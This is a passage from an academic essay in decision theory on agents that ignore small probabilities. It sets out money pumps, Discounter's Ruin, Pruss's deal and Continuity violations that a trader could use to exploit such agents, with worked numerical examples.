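Suppose the trader postpones all the draws until the end. After accepting two offers, the agent has a 0.00099975 chance of at least one disaster, just under the threshold. A third offer would raise that to 0.00149925. A tail discounter ignores 0.001 of this probability and counts the rest, so it values the three offers together at about −$497 and refuses the third. The trader can keep the agent accepting only by settling each draw before making the next offer. Any past loss then affects all the agent's options equally, and the only remaining risk comes from the new offer.

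Even this fails if a tail discounter knows that exactly 10,000 offers are coming and reasons backward from the last. It will accept the last offer, and also the one before it, because the two risks together are negligible. It refuses the third from last because accepting would mean bearing three risks, and it refuses every earlier offer for the same reason. The agent therefore accepts only two of the 10,000 offers and earns $2.

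The agent escapes this scheme only because, when it evaluates each offer, it counts the risks it expects to take later. Under baseline stochastic discounting, the agent can instead consider only what the present offer would change, and it then accepts all 10,000 risks. However, a discounter that counts its other prospects may have to pay Pascal's mugger.

Most agents don't know how many offers are coming, so they can't reason backward from the last one. They need some other way to take the rest of the series into account.

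### Judging similar choices together

In *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016), Yoaav Isaacs objected to ignoring small probabilities. According to Kosonen, he presents a problem for agents who ignore them when making choices over time. Nicholas Smith, who had defended ignoring small probabilities in 2014, responded in *Infinite Decisions and Rationally Negligible Probabilities* (2016), and Monton responded in 2019. Kosonen reports that both say an agent ought to evaluate relevantly similar choices collectively.

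Our agent would then apply the threshold to a policy of accepting such offers. It would accept a policy covering two offers but refuse one covering three. It would value a policy of accepting 10,000 offers at a loss of about $5 million, so it would turn the trader down from the start.

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton tells agents to discount "possibilities that have very small probabilities of occurring". The reply is compatible with this wording, because the probability of a disaster somewhere in 10,000 offers isn't very small. But the wording also applies to a disaster in the present offer, which is very improbable, so it doesn't settle which choices the agent should group together.

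*Risk Aversion and the Long Run* shows that grouping also affects choices under a related theory, Buchak's risk-weighted theory. It discusses a colleague of the economist Paul Samuelson who refused an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Buchak's theory can explain both answers. If an agent values money linearly and squares the probability of doing at least as well as each outcome, a single bet is worth −$25 to it, while a hundred bets are worth $4,004.56. The agent accepts any series of three or more. Our agent's verdict also changes at three, but from acceptance to refusal.

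The paper describes a common standard on which a decision problem should include everything that could change the agent's preference among its options. If Buchak's agents also keep to their plans, this standard requires them to include every risky choice they expect to face, and their aversion to small bets almost disappears. The paper considers letting agents frame their problems more narrowly, but argues that the theory's advice would then depend on the framing and give them little guidance. It presents this as a challenge to alternatives to expected utility theory more generally.

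Tail discounting is an extreme case of Buchak's theory, so the challenge applies to it too. If the group contains only nearly identical offers, a trader can exploit the group's boundaries. If it contains every small risk the agent will ever take, the agent can ignore very few of them. For a driver who makes two trips a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash, the combined risk would reach our agent's threshold in about 500 days.

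A discounter who uses the wide group may give up less than it seems. Monton wanted to resist the mugger and the St. Petersburg game, and an agent can do that without ignoring car crashes. If the mugger's promise has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being true, our agent would need about a trillion independent offers like it before the chance that at least one was true reached 0.001. The agent can therefore count the ordinary risks of a lifetime together and still refuse the mugger, unless it already has a non-negligible chance of something equally good.

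### An adversary who attacks the grouping

An agent that judges choices together has to estimate how many are coming, and the trader may be the one who decides. Suppose that after each offer the agent gives probability c to receiving another. If it accepts every offer, and each has a probability p of disaster, the chance P of at least one disaster is

P = p / (1 − c(1 − p))

When p is 0.0005, P reaches the threshold when c is just over one half. So an agent that thinks another offer is less likely than not will accept the present one, even if it judges the whole series together. A trader who always seems about to leave can therefore get the agent to accept one offer after another. This should eventually stop working, because an agent that learns from experience will stop believing that each offer is the last. The agent is in more danger if each offer seems to come from someone new.

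The trader can also make the offers look unrelated. It might ask the agent to insure two ships, guarantee two loans, underwrite two harvests and so on, through 5,000 kinds of business. The chance of at least one disaster in each pair is 0.00099975, which the agent ignores. There are still 10,000 risks in total, and the chance of at least one disaster among them is 99.3%.

A defender can reply that these offers are relevantly similar, because each pays the agent a small fee to bear a small chance of a large loss. This view of similarity is reasonable, and it defeats the disguise if the agent recognises what it is being offered. But it also pushes the agent towards the widest group, since people routinely accept a small chance of serious harm for a modest benefit.

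Spreading the offers over time also tests the agent's memory. At one a day, 1,000 offers take less than three years. An agent could group its risks by calendar year and accept at most two of these offers each year. Over 50 years it would then accept 100, with a 4.9% chance of disaster. This is far below 99.3% but still 49 times the threshold.

A yearly limit can also force the agent to refuse an offer exactly like those it has already accepted. Suppose the limit allows two such offers a year, and the agent has accepted two without a loss. Those risks are over and can't harm it now, yet it must refuse the third offer. It can defend the refusal only by appealing to a policy it adopted earlier, which is a form of resolute choice.

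How much protection an agent needs depends on its threshold and on how often it chooses. If the threshold is Buffon's 1 in 10,000 and each risk is just below it, accepting about 6,900 offers brings the chance of disaster to one half. With Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, it takes about 1.4 quadrillion offers. An agent accepting one every second would need 44 million years, so for a single person with Monton's threshold, such a series is only a theoretical problem. A million copies of one system, each accepting at the same rate, would need 44 years.

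### Risks spread over many people

The trader can also spread its offers across many agents. If it makes one offer to each of 10,000 discounters, they all accept, and on average five of them lose $1 million. No individual is likely to lose, so none can find the danger by reviewing its own choices.

Kosonen gives an example in which an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless someone stops it. There are many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of success, and using one requires a small sacrifice from its operator. If every operator ignores that chance and does nothing, the asteroid almost certainly hits, although together they could almost certainly have stopped it. With the numbers used above, if 10,000 systems each had a 0.0005 chance of success, the probability that at least one would succeed is 0.993.

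The operators can solve the problem by asking whether they have a non-negligible chance of success together. But then an operator should use its system if thousands of other operators exist and leave it idle if none do, even though its own chance of success is the same in both cases. Kosonen points out that this violates Separability, the principle that what an agent ought to do doesn't depend on the choices facing distant people whom it can't affect. She notes that Separability also conflicts with stochastic dominance in some cases, so no theory can satisfy both. But discounters violate Separability even when the agents' results are probabilistically independent, which may be worse.

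Risks can accumulate without an adversary. Safety regulators sometimes set a cutoff and ignore any risk below it. In *An Analysis of the de minimis Strategy for Risk Management*, Mumpower (1986) finds that this is probably helpful or harmless in most cases, but that the actual risk can sometimes differ greatly from the nominal one. For example, if a regulator applies a cutoff of 0.001 to 1,000 independent hazards that each fall just below it, the chance that at least one causes harm is about 63%. Mumpower concludes that regulators should evaluate such strategies by the whole portfolio of risks. Smith and Monton gave a similar answer to Isaacs.

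*Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* likewise says that the aggregation of multiple risks has received too little attention. *Why De Minimis?* (2007) argues that only policymakers' bounded rationality could justify cutoffs below which risks are ignored, and that it is unclear which cutoffs this would justify. That justification is weaker if a regulator has to add up all the small risks before deciding whether to ignore one.

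### Discounter's Ruin

In the series of small risks, each offer raises the chance of an outcome the agent ignores. A trader can also start with a chance the agent counts and reduce it step by step. Kosonen calls her example of this Discounter's Ruin. She uses a threshold just below 0.01, but the same gambles work against our agent.

| Gamble | What the agent gives up | With probability 0.01 | With probability 0.99 | Value to a tail discounter |
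|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | nothing | $10 | −$0.01 | $0.08 |
| B | $10 | $10,000 | −$10 | $80.27 |
| C | $10,000 | $10 million | −$10,000 | $80,271 |

The trader offers A. If the agent wins $10, the trader offers to exchange the winnings for B, and if it wins again, for C. The chance of winning each gamble is ten times the threshold, so the agent takes it into account. The agent accepts each offer because it values the new gamble more than what it would give up.

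Accepting all three offers gives the agent a one-in-a-million chance of winning $10 million, a 0.99 chance of losing a cent, a 0.0099 chance of losing $10 and a 0.000099 chance of losing $10,000. If the trader had offered this as a single gamble, the agent would have ignored the prize and valued the gamble at a loss of about ten cents. Kosonen observes that an agent that accepts a long chain of these offers in effect doesn't discount small probabilities at all.

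A lower threshold helps much less against Discounter's Ruin than against a series of separate risks. The probabilities of winning multiply, so eight such gambles in a row have a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of success, which is below even Monton's threshold. The trader therefore needs only eight offers to lead an agent with that threshold into a long shot that its rule was meant to refuse. In the earlier scheme, the trader needed about 1.4 quadrillion offers to bring the chance of disaster to one half.

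However, the chain is a poor way for a trader to make money. The combined gamble has an expected value of $8.90 to the agent, so a trader who honours the prizes loses that much on average. An expected utility maximizer who knew what the three gambles amounted to would accept them all. The chain is profitable only for a trader who can't or won't pay the largest prizes, and even that trader usually collects one cent. The agent's loss matters mainly because, by its own rule, the whole chain was not worth entering.

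If the agent judged the gambles together, it would refuse the chain. But it might then have to turn down B after winning A, even though it would pay $10 for B if B were offered on its own.

An agent that uses backward induction chooses differently. It knows the chain has three gambles and predicts that it will accept C if it gets that far. Accepting B would therefore mean playing both B and C, which together have only a 0.0001 chance of winning, and the agent ignores a chance that small. So it will refuse B and keep the $10. Knowing this, it can safely accept A.

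If the trader adds a fourth gamble on the same pattern, the agent reverses its answers to the first three. It will accept the fourth, so it will refuse C, accept B and refuse A. It never plays two gambles in a row, but it has to know how many gambles will be offered before it can decide whether to accept the first.

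## Testing the rule on mixed gambles and staged trades

A trader who sells small risks one after another needs either many offers or an agent that doesn't know how many are coming. The scheme that causes discounters the most trouble needs only two offers. The agent knows about both offers and all the probabilities in advance, and tail discounting doesn't protect it.

### How mixing reverses a preference

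The scheme takes advantage of the discounter's violation of Independence: mixing can reverse its preferences. Suppose our agent can have one of two prospects:

- A: a 0.5 chance of $1,000, and otherwise nothing
- B: $100 for certain

It values A at $500 and B at $100, so it prefers A.

Now suppose that some event E has a probability of 0.0015. An "A ticket" gives the agent A if E happens and nothing otherwise, and a "B ticket" does the same for B. The agent ignores the A ticket's 0.00075 chance of paying $1,000 but counts the B ticket's 0.0015 chance of paying $100. So it prefers the B ticket, even though the tickets differ only if E happens, and in that case it would rather have A.

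Kosonen shows that a trader can always find suitable numbers. If A's prize has probability q and the threshold is t, the trader needs an event whose probability p satisfies

pq < t ≤ p

With q at 0.5, any p from 0.001 to just under 0.002 works. Since q is less than one, some p fits however low the threshold is, so a discounter can't avoid the problem by choosing its threshold more carefully.

Kosonen finds that naive, lexical, state, stochastic and tail discounting all violate Independence in this way, though the numbers sometimes need adjusting. A pairwise state discounter, for example, treats "E happens and A wins" and "E happens and A loses" as separate states. Each has a probability of 0.00075, so the agent ignores both, and the tie-breaker favours the A ticket. But if A offers a 0.2 chance of $1,000, the losing state has a probability of 0.0012, so the agent counts it and prefers the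 B ticket, even though it still prefers A to B when offered them directly.

The weakest version of Independence that Gustafsson discusses forbids only this: an agent that prefers X to Y must not prefer the mixture containing Y to the mixture containing X. Our agent violates even this version, and the money pump Gustafsson uses to defend it needs fewer assumptions than his money pumps for the stronger versions.

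People who doubt Independence usually have a different pattern in mind. In one of Gustafsson's examples, simplified from a well-known variation on a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, someone prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, because they don't want to risk getting nothing. But they prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because now they might get nothing either way. This person switches from the safer option to the riskier one after mixing. Our agent switches the other way, giving up a certain $100 for a gamble but preferring the likelier prize once both prizes are unlikely. So the wish to hold on to a sure thing, which makes the Allais pattern look reasonable to many people, doesn't help to justify our agent's reversal.

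### Paying for what it already has

Kosonen uses the reversal to build what she calls the Independence Money Pump. Gustafsson uses the same design and traces it to earlier work by Peter Hammond and Katie Steele. With our numbers, it goes as follows.

The agent starts with a B ticket. Before anyone knows whether E will happen, the trader offers an identical ticket in exchange for the agent's ticket plus one cent. If the agent accepts, it makes no further choices. If it refuses and E happens, it wins $100, and the trader offers to swap that $100 for A. If it refuses and E doesn't happen, it gets nothing and the trader makes no second offer.

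Our agent uses backward induction, so it considers the second offer first. By the time it receives that offer, E has happened, and A has a 0.5 chance of paying $1,000. The agent would therefore choose A, which it values at $500, over the $100.

It then returns to the first offer. It has three possible plans, and their values depend on the theory it uses.

| Plan | What it gives the agent | Naive discounting | Tail discounting | Expected utility |
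|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the cent | B ticket, less one cent | 14 cents | 4.01 cents | 14 cents |
| Refuse, then keep the $100 | B ticket | 15 cents | 5.01 cents | 15 cents |
| Refuse, then swap for A | A ticket | 0 | 0 | 75 cents |

A discounter likes the middle plan best but knows it wouldn't follow through, because it would swap the $100 for A. If it refuses the first offer, it will therefore end up with an A ticket, which it values at nothing. So it pays the cent, which leaves it with something it does value.

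For the tail discounter, trimming cuts the chance of winning $100 from 0.0015 to 0.0005. Dividing by the remaining total probability of 0.998 gives the B ticket a value of 5.01 cents. A tail discounter would therefore pay any fee up to about five cents, and a naive discounter would pay any fee below 15 cents. Baseline stochastic discounting gives the same figures here as naive discounting.

The agent has now paid for something it could have kept for free. If E happens, it has $99.99 instead of $100, and if E doesn't happen, it has lost a cent instead of breaking even. Either way, it is one cent worse off than if it had refused both offers, which is a sure loss like the professor's.

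An expected utility maximizer with the same information would also swap the $100 for A, but it refuses to pay to prevent the swap because it values the A ticket at 75 cents and the B ticket at 15 cents. The trader would then lose 60 cents on average, because it would have a 0.0015 chance of having to sell a gamble worth $500 for $100. A discounter pays at the start, so the trader collects its cent without ever having to supply A.

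If E happened, the discounter would regard the chance to swap as a gain of $400. Yet before it knows whether E will happen, it pays to make sure that it never gets that chance. Kosonen notes that, more generally, agents who violate Independence will avoid free information. Here, the agent would rather commit now than choose after finding out about E.

Gustafsson holds that any payment, however small, for what an agent could have kept is enough to make the argument work. But the fee can be large. Suppose A is instead a 0.002 chance of $1 million, B is still $100, and E has a probability of 0.4. A tail discounter values A at $1,002, so it would take A over B. The A ticket has only a 0.0008 chance of paying, so the agent values it at nothing. It values the B ticket at $39.98 and will therefore pay $39 for a copy of the B ticket it already holds.

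A lower threshold doesn't reduce this fee. With Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, the trader could keep B and E as they are and make A a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of a quintillion dollars. If the agent's utility equals dollars, it would value A at about $500 under tail discounting but still ignore the prize on the A ticket, so it would again pay nearly $40. The lower threshold helps only because the trader has to promise a far larger prize, and the agent may not believe the promise.

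### Why judging the choices together does not help

Smith and Monton responded to the earlier series of small risks by telling agents to evaluate similar choices together. Kosonen says this reply doesn't work here. She doesn't explain why, but the reason is fairly clear from the structure of the pump.

In the earlier scheme, the agent went wrong because it looked at each risk separately and never noticed that they added up. Here, it considers both offers and their possible consequences before its first choice, and it pays the cent because of that analysis. Judging the two choices together would not help, because the agent already knows that refusing both is the best plan. Its problem is that it won't follow the plan if E happens. Following it anyway would be resolute choice, which has to be defended separately.

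The agent could also group this encounter with others like it. If it expected two independent encounters, holding an A ticket in each would give it about a 0.0015 chance of winning at least one $1,000 prize. That chance is large enough to count, so the agent would prefer a policy of holding A tickets to a policy of holding B tickets, and would refuse to pay. But the trader needs to meet the agent only once. And if the trader knew how many encounters the agent was grouping, it could make E less likely in each, and reduce the fee, until the chance of winning any A prize across the group fell below the threshold again.

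### Agents that do not look ahead

The agent pays the cent because it predicts its own later choice. A myopic agent makes no such prediction, so it compares the B ticket with the same ticket minus a cent and refuses to pay. If E happens, it swaps its $100 for A. It therefore ends up with an A ticket, which it valued at nothing at the start, but without paying the cent.

Kosonen exploits this agent by reversing the scheme. The agent starts with an A ticket, and the trader offers to swap it for a B ticket for a one-cent fee. Under tail discounting, the agent values the A ticket at nothing and the B ticket at 5.01 cents, so it accepts. If E happens, the trader offers A in place of the $100, without returning the cent, and the agent accepts again. If E doesn't happen, both tickets are worthless. In every state, the agent ends up with what its original A ticket would have given it, less one cent.

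An agent that uses foresight refuses the trade. It knows that it would swap back to A if E happened, so the B ticket would amount to an A ticket that cost a cent, which it values at minus one cent. Kosonen confirms that backward induction lets the agent avoid exploitation in this version.

Planning without predicting one's own later choices doesn't help either. Gustafsson calls this naive choice, which differs from myopic choice and is unrelated to naive discounting. A naive chooser picks the plan that now looks best and takes its first step without asking whether it will complete the plan. In the reverse scheme, the best plan is to buy the B ticket and keep the $100 if E happens. The naive chooser buys the ticket intending to do this, but abandons the plan when the trader offers A.

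A trader who doesn't know how an agent chooses could start with the reverse scheme, because a refusal costs the trader nothing. If the agent refuses, the trader learns that it may look ahead, but not whether it is a discounter. It is then risky to offer the original scheme, because an expected utility maximizer would also have refused the reverse scheme, and would cost the trader 60 cents on average in the original.

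### Pruss's deal

Pruss (2023), in *Some problems with neglecting small probabilities*, describes a scheme in which the agent buys a contract and then pays to get rid of it. He says he is friendly to the idea of neglecting tiny probabilities, but he presents the scheme as a difficulty for it.

The scheme uses a bad gamble whose gains and losses are both too likely for the agent to ignore. For our agent, suppose the gamble pays $100 with probability 0.004 and costs $1,000 with probability 0.002. A naive discounter values it at −$1.60 and a tail discounter at about −$0.70, so neither would accept it.

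Now suppose the agent has to play the gamble only if a die shows 1 or 2. Its chance of winning $100 falls to about 0.00133, which it still considers, but its chance of losing $1,000 falls to about 0.00067, which it ignores. It values this one-in-three chance of playing at about 13 cents under naive discounting and 3.3 cents under tail discounting, so under either rule it will pay two cents for a contract that gives it this chance. An expected utility maximizer would value the same chance at about minus 53 cents.

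Then someone rolls the die. If it shows 1 or 2, the agent has to play the gamble and wants to get out. If it shows any other number, the contract will pay nothing, and the agent has spent two cents on it. The trader offers to cancel the contract and return the two cents for a fee of one cent. The agent accepts in either case. It is now one cent poorer than when it started, and the trader can offer the contract again.

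Pruss points out that reducing small probabilities gradually, instead of cutting them off sharply, doesn't solve this problem. As long as the agent completely ignores some probabilities but not others, the trader can find a gamble that the agent would refuse even though it would accept a smaller chance of the same gamble.

This scheme also fails against an agent that knows the whole series of offers and looks ahead. The agent sees that it would end up paying to cancel the contract whatever the die showed. Signing would therefore mean a certain loss of one cent, so it doesn't sign. If it didn't know about the later offer to cancel, it might sign, but that would not be a fair test by Gustafsson's standard.

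But the trader can change the deal so that foresight makes the agent pay. Suppose the agent has the contract at a price of two cents. Before the die roll, the trader offers to make the contract final for one more cent. If the agent refuses, it may cancel for free after the roll and get its two cents back. It foresees that it would cancel whatever the die showed, which would leave it with nothing. Under tail discounting, buying a final contract for three cents in total is worth about a third of a cent to it, so it pays. It has then paid a cent to give up its free right to cancel, when it could have kept the contract at the original price by refusing the offer and not cancelling after the roll.

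Pruss thinks it may be worth accepting the unwelcome conclusion of his argument. In a comment below the essay, he adds that such problems push him away from variants of standard decision theory and towards a "complex and messy" system of species-relative norms of rationality. Under that system, ignoring small probabilities could be rational for humans, but they still wouldn't have a rule that a trader can't exploit.

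### How far the pump depends on backward induction

The Independence Money Pump works only against an agent that predicts its later choices, so one could defend the discounter by questioning that method of prediction.

Backward induction has a well-known weakness, which Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) discuss in connection with circular preferences in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. To find out whether a choice is rational, an agent has to predict what it would do after each alternative, including any that are irrational. The method assumes that after an irrational choice the agent would go on choosing rationally and would still trust itself to do so. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz find this implausible, since an agent that has just acted irrationally has some reason to expect that it will do so again, and irrational choices might even become a habit.

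The weakness affects an older money pump that Rabinowicz published in 2000. The dean offers the professor the same trades as before, but repeats any offer the professor refuses, up to a total of three offers. By backward induction, the professor should accept all three and pay for the contract he started with. But this reasoning requires him to predict how he would choose after refusing trades he should have accepted. In Gustafsson's example, the professor expects to make certain mistakes, but only after he has already chosen irrationally. Given those expectations, he should refuse the first trade, and the dean can't exploit him.

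Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoid the problem by using schemes in which every choice that backward induction recommends is the agent's last. They call such decision problems "BI-terminating". Their example is the Upfront Money Pump, in which the professor pays a fee at once to keep his contract. The agent needs to assume only that it will choose rationally, and trust itself to do so, at points it can reach without choosing irrationally.

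Their paper is about circular preferences, which a tail discounter need not have. But the Independence Money Pump has the same feature, because the agent has no further choices after paying the cent or after swapping the $100 for A. So Gustafsson relies on only the weaker assumption when he uses the pump to defend Independence.

The argument for the discounter is a proof by contradiction. Suppose it would be rational to refuse to pay the cent. The agent could then reach the second offer without having chosen irrationally, so it would choose rationally there, and would expect to. It would swap the $100 for A. Refusing would therefore leave it with an A ticket, which it values less than the B ticket minus a cent. So refusing is not rational, which contradicts the supposition.

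This shows that refusing is irrational, but paying might be irrational too. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz consider the same gap in their own argument and reply that one can consistently suppose that paying is rational. Paying is clearly rational if the agent expects to make the later trade, and the agent may well expect to.

The discounter can be exploited even if it is unsure about its later choice. Suppose it thinks it would make the swap with probability r if it got the chance. Refusing to pay then gives it a 0.0015(1 − r) chance of $100 and a 0.00075r chance of $1,000. A tail discounter values this at about 5.01 − 7.5r cents if r is below two-thirds, and at nothing if r is higher. Paying is worth 4.01 cents, so a tail discounter pays if it thinks the chance that it would swap is more than about 13%. For a naive discounter, the threshold is about 7%. The same figures apply if the agent is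 sure it would swap but doubts that the trader will make the second offer. Doubting its later choice would prevent exploitation only if the agent were fairly sure that it would turn down a gamble it values at five times what it holds.

One of the pump's other assumptions is that an agent with a strict preference will pay at least some small price to satisfy it. Our agent would do so here because it values the B ticket at several cents more than the A ticket. It would not if it preferred the B ticket only on a tie-breaker, since any fee would then outweigh the preference.

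A more important assumption is what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that only the parts of the decision tree an agent can still reach should affect which options are rational. Once E has happened, the agent should compare $100 with A as if it had never faced the earlier offer. An agent that uses resolute choice rejects this principle because it follows a plan it has already made. Another reply is that the better plan was never really available to an agent that wouldn't carry it out. This reply is relevant to whether the loss shows that the agent is irrational, but it doesn't prevent the loss.

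### An argument from ambiguity

*Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson 2026) makes the structure of all these schemes easier to see. It discusses a different kind of agent, one who cares how clear their evidence about a probability is. Suppose a patient can choose a well-studied procedure that has exactly a 50% chance of curing them, or either of two new procedures. Nobody knows how likely each new procedure is to succeed, but the patient knows that exactly one of them would. A patient who prefers the well-studied procedure to each of the new ones is averse to ambiguity.

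The first of the argument's two steps is to derive what Elga and Gustafsson call an anticipated preference reversal. An agent has one if it now prefers X to Y, but knows that it will find Y at least as good as X whether it learns that some proposition is true or learns that it is false.

To see where the reversal comes from, suppose someone would rather bet on a fair coin landing heads than on extraterrestrial life existing, and would also rather bet against heads than against extraterrestrial life. They then learn whether the two claims match, meaning that both are true or both are false. If the claims match, a bet on heads is equivalent to a bet on extraterrestrial life, and the two bets against are also equivalent. If they don't match, a bet on heads is equivalent to a bet against extraterrestrial life, and a bet against heads is equivalent to a bet on extraterrestrial life. The person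 must then find one of these two pairs at least as good as the other. If they choose the pair that includes the bet on extraterrestrial life, they no longer prefer betting on heads to betting on extraterrestrial life. If they choose the other pair, they no longer prefer betting against heads to betting against extraterrestrial life.

The next step turns any anticipated reversal into a money pump. The agent starts with a slightly worse version of X, such as X less a small fee, and can pay a little more to keep it for good. If it refuses, it will learn whether the proposition is true and then choose between what it holds and Y. It knows that it would choose Y either way. Since it now prefers X to Y even after paying both amounts, it pays, although it could have kept what it held for free by refusing and then turning down Y.

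Elga and Gustafsson avoid the contested assumption that an agent will choose rationally after an irrational choice. They can do so because their scheme is BI-terminating, meaning that at every choice point, backward induction recommends an option that leaves no further choices. An earlier argument by Teddy Seidenfeld, also aimed at ambiguity-averse agents, relied on a stronger form of backward induction.

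Elga and Gustafsson apply the argument to ambiguity, not to thresholds. Their derivation of a reversal doesn't carry over to our agent, because the agent knows the odds of every gamble and isn't averse to ambiguity. But the argument's second step applies to any anticipated reversal, and our agent anticipates one. Before it learns whether E has happened, it prefers the B ticket to the A ticket. If it learns that E has happened, it prefers A to $100. If it learns that E hasn't happened, it is indifferent between the tickets, because both are worth nothing.

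We can check the result with the same numbers. Suppose the agent starts with a B ticket that has already cost it one cent, and the trader asks for another cent to make that ticket final. A tail discounter values the final ticket at about three cents. If it refuses to pay, it will end up with an A ticket whether or not E happens, because it prefers A to $99.99 and would rather have nothing than lose a cent. It now values the A ticket at nothing, so it pays the second cent.

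So the method also works against discounters once the reversal is in place, and it doesn't depend on ambiguity. But it adds less than one might expect, because the Independence Money Pump was already BI-terminating and so didn't need the contested assumption either. The two schemes are nearly the same, except that Elga and Gustafsson's trader makes the second offer whether or not E happens, while Kosonen's makes it only if E happens.

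Their appendix adds a scheme for agents that don't look ahead. The agent starts with a slightly improved version of Y, trades it for a slightly worse version of X, and then trades X for plain Y after learning whether the proposition is true. Kosonen's reverse scheme follows this pattern, with the A ticket as Y and the B ticket as X. Pruss's deal does too, with no contract as Y and the contract as X.

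A single reversal therefore lets the trader take money from either kind of agent. A discounter that ignores its later choices buys something it will pay to give up, and one that predicts those choices pays to stop itself from making a trade it would later want.

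## Testing the rule at the edge of its threshold

A trader can also take money from our agent in a single trade. Looking ahead would not protect the agent, because it has no later choice to make.

The agent will pay heavily to raise its chance of $1 million from 0.0009999 to 0.001, and a trader can use this by offering to replace a defective ticket. Suppose the agent holds a ticket in a draw with a 0.001 chance of paying $1 million, but the ticket has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being void. Its chance of winning is therefore 0.001 × 0.9999 = 0.0009999. The agent values this ticket at nothing and a sound one at $1,000, so it will pay $999 to swap them. An expected utility maximizer would pay at most ten cents, because it already values the defective ticket at $999.90.

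The trader now holds the defective ticket, whose winnings will cover the prize on the sound one unless the defective ticket is void. So the trader has to pay $1 million out of pocket only if the ticket is void and the draw comes up, which has a probability of one in ten million and costs ten cents on average. If the ticket were void only one time in a million, the improvement would be worth a tenth of a cent, and the agent would still pay $999 for it.

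The agent ends up with a sound ticket, which is worth $1,000 on average, so the price is not unreasonable. The agent's mistake, if it is one, is to treat the ticket it already had as worthless. A trader could exploit that more directly by buying the defective ticket for a cent and keeping it.

### Whether the threshold itself counts

Gustafsson illustrates a violation of Continuity with someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and either to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death for the sake of the second bar. Our agent has preferences of the same form, although nothing terrible is at stake. It prefers a sound ticket to a certain $100, and $100 to nothing. By Continuity, a ticket with a slight enough defect should still be better than $100. But any defect lowers the chance of winning below 0.001, which makes the ticket worthless to the agent.

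This happens because 0.001 is the lowest probability the agent counts. It could instead count only probabilities above 0.001. Kosonen shows that this avoids the violation, because any probability above the threshold can fall a little and still be above it. For example, a ticket with a 0.0011 chance of winning would still have a 0.001045 chance if it were void one time in 20.

However, the revised rule violates another version of the axiom, Mixture Continuity. This version requires that, for any prospects X, Y and Z, the set of values of p for which XpZ is at least as good as Y is closed, meaning that it includes its endpoints. The set of values for which Y is at least as good as XpZ must also be closed.

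Let X be $1 million, Y $100 and Z nothing. For every p above 0.001, the agent values the mixture at more than $1,000, so it prefers the mixture to $100. At exactly 0.001 it values the mixture at nothing, so there is no lowest probability at which the mixture is at least as good as $100. Gustafsson notes that Mixture Continuity is the stronger axiom for agents that satisfy Completeness and Transitivity, so an agent that counts 0.001 violates both.

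The trader only has to adjust the scheme slightly. The agent now ignores a ticket with exactly a 0.001 chance of winning, but will pay $1,000 to raise that chance to 0.0010001, an improvement again worth ten cents.

### Continuity or dominance

Kosonen's third case, which concerns ties, shows that an agent that ignores improbable outcomes must violate either Continuity or statewise dominance, whether or not it ignores outcomes with a probability exactly at the threshold. In the version below, F and G differ only in a state that the agent ignores.

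| | State 1 (0.0005) | State 2 (0.5) | State 3 (0.4995) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | $1,000,000 | $100 | $0 |
| G | $900,000 | $100 | $0 |

Under naive discounting, both prospects are worth about $50.03. If the agent is indifferent between them, it violates statewise dominance, because F is better in state 1 and no worse elsewhere. If it instead follows Monton's suggestion and uses dominance to break the tie, it prefers F to G, and G to nothing. Continuity then requires some mixture of F with nothing to be better than G. But any such mixture lowers the chance of winning $100, which is large enough for the agent to count. Every mixture is therefore worth slightly less than G, so the tie-breaker doesn't apply and the agent violates Continuity.

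Kosonen argues that the agent should not ignore a tiny chance of getting nothing in place of F, because F already has a substantial chance of paying nothing, and the mixture only adds to a probability that the agent counts. A state discounter might escape by treating the extra chance as a separate, negligible state, but it would still violate Mixture Continuity.

A trader can exploit these preferences too. If the agent holds F with a one-in-a-million chance that it is void, the agent will exchange it for a G with no such risk. The agent gives up a 0.0005 chance of an extra $100,000, worth $50 on average, for an improvement worth about a twentieth of a cent. Kosonen considers this scheme less profitable than the earlier one, because the trader has only a negligible chance of being paid.

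### Threshold Timidity

Beckstead and Thomas describe the same defect in terms of the agent's preferences, without any fees. They call a theory timid if an agent following it would sometimes pass up an arbitrarily large increase in a payoff to avoid a tiny decrease in its probability. Threshold Timidity is a stronger condition. It says that, for some probability threshold, a finite positive payoff with a probability below the threshold is never better than one with a probability above it, however much better the first payoff is and however close the two probabilities are.

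A theory that caps utility is also timid, but only about payoffs already close to the cap, whereas Threshold Timidity applies to payoffs of any size. Our agent would exchange a 0.0009999 chance of $1 trillion for a 0.0010001 chance of $1, giving up about $1 billion in expected value.

Beckstead and Thomas find the corresponding condition for losses especially implausible. Our agent would rather have a 0.0009999 chance of losing $1 trillion than a 0.001 chance of losing $1. If it had a 0.001 chance of losing $1 million, it would pay $999 to reduce that chance to 0.0009999, but then wouldn't pay a cent to remove the rest. An expected utility maximizer would pay up to ten cents for the small reduction and up to $999.90 to remove the remaining risk.

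### Shrinking probabilities gradually

The agent overpays because its valuation jumps from $0 to $1,000 at a single point. Kosonen reports a remedy from Monton, which she calls Regressive Discounting. It reduces probabilities just above the threshold, but not to zero. She replies that a trader may be able to offset the reduction by offering a larger prize, so the agent would still pay a significant sum.

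The strength of this reply depends on whether the reduction leaves a gap at the threshold. Suppose the agent halves probabilities at or just above 0.001. It then values a 0.001 chance of $1 million at $500, and a 0.0009999 chance at nothing. The trader can double the prize to $2 million and charge almost $1,000 again, so Kosonen's reply works against this rule.

Now suppose the agent counts a probability of 0.001 as zero, and the counted probability rises steadily to the full value at 0.002. For a probability p between those points, the agent uses 2(p − 0.001). It would pay 20 cents to increase its chance of $1 million from 0.001 to 0.0010001, an improvement worth 10 cents on average. With a prize of $1 trillion, it would pay $200,000 for an improvement worth $100,000. A larger prize raises the fee without changing the ratio, so the agent never pays more than twice what the change is worth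 on average.

A ceiling on utility would stop the trader from raising the prize indefinitely. But Kosonen points out that an agent with a low enough ceiling wouldn't need to discount small probabilities.

### Capping and trimming

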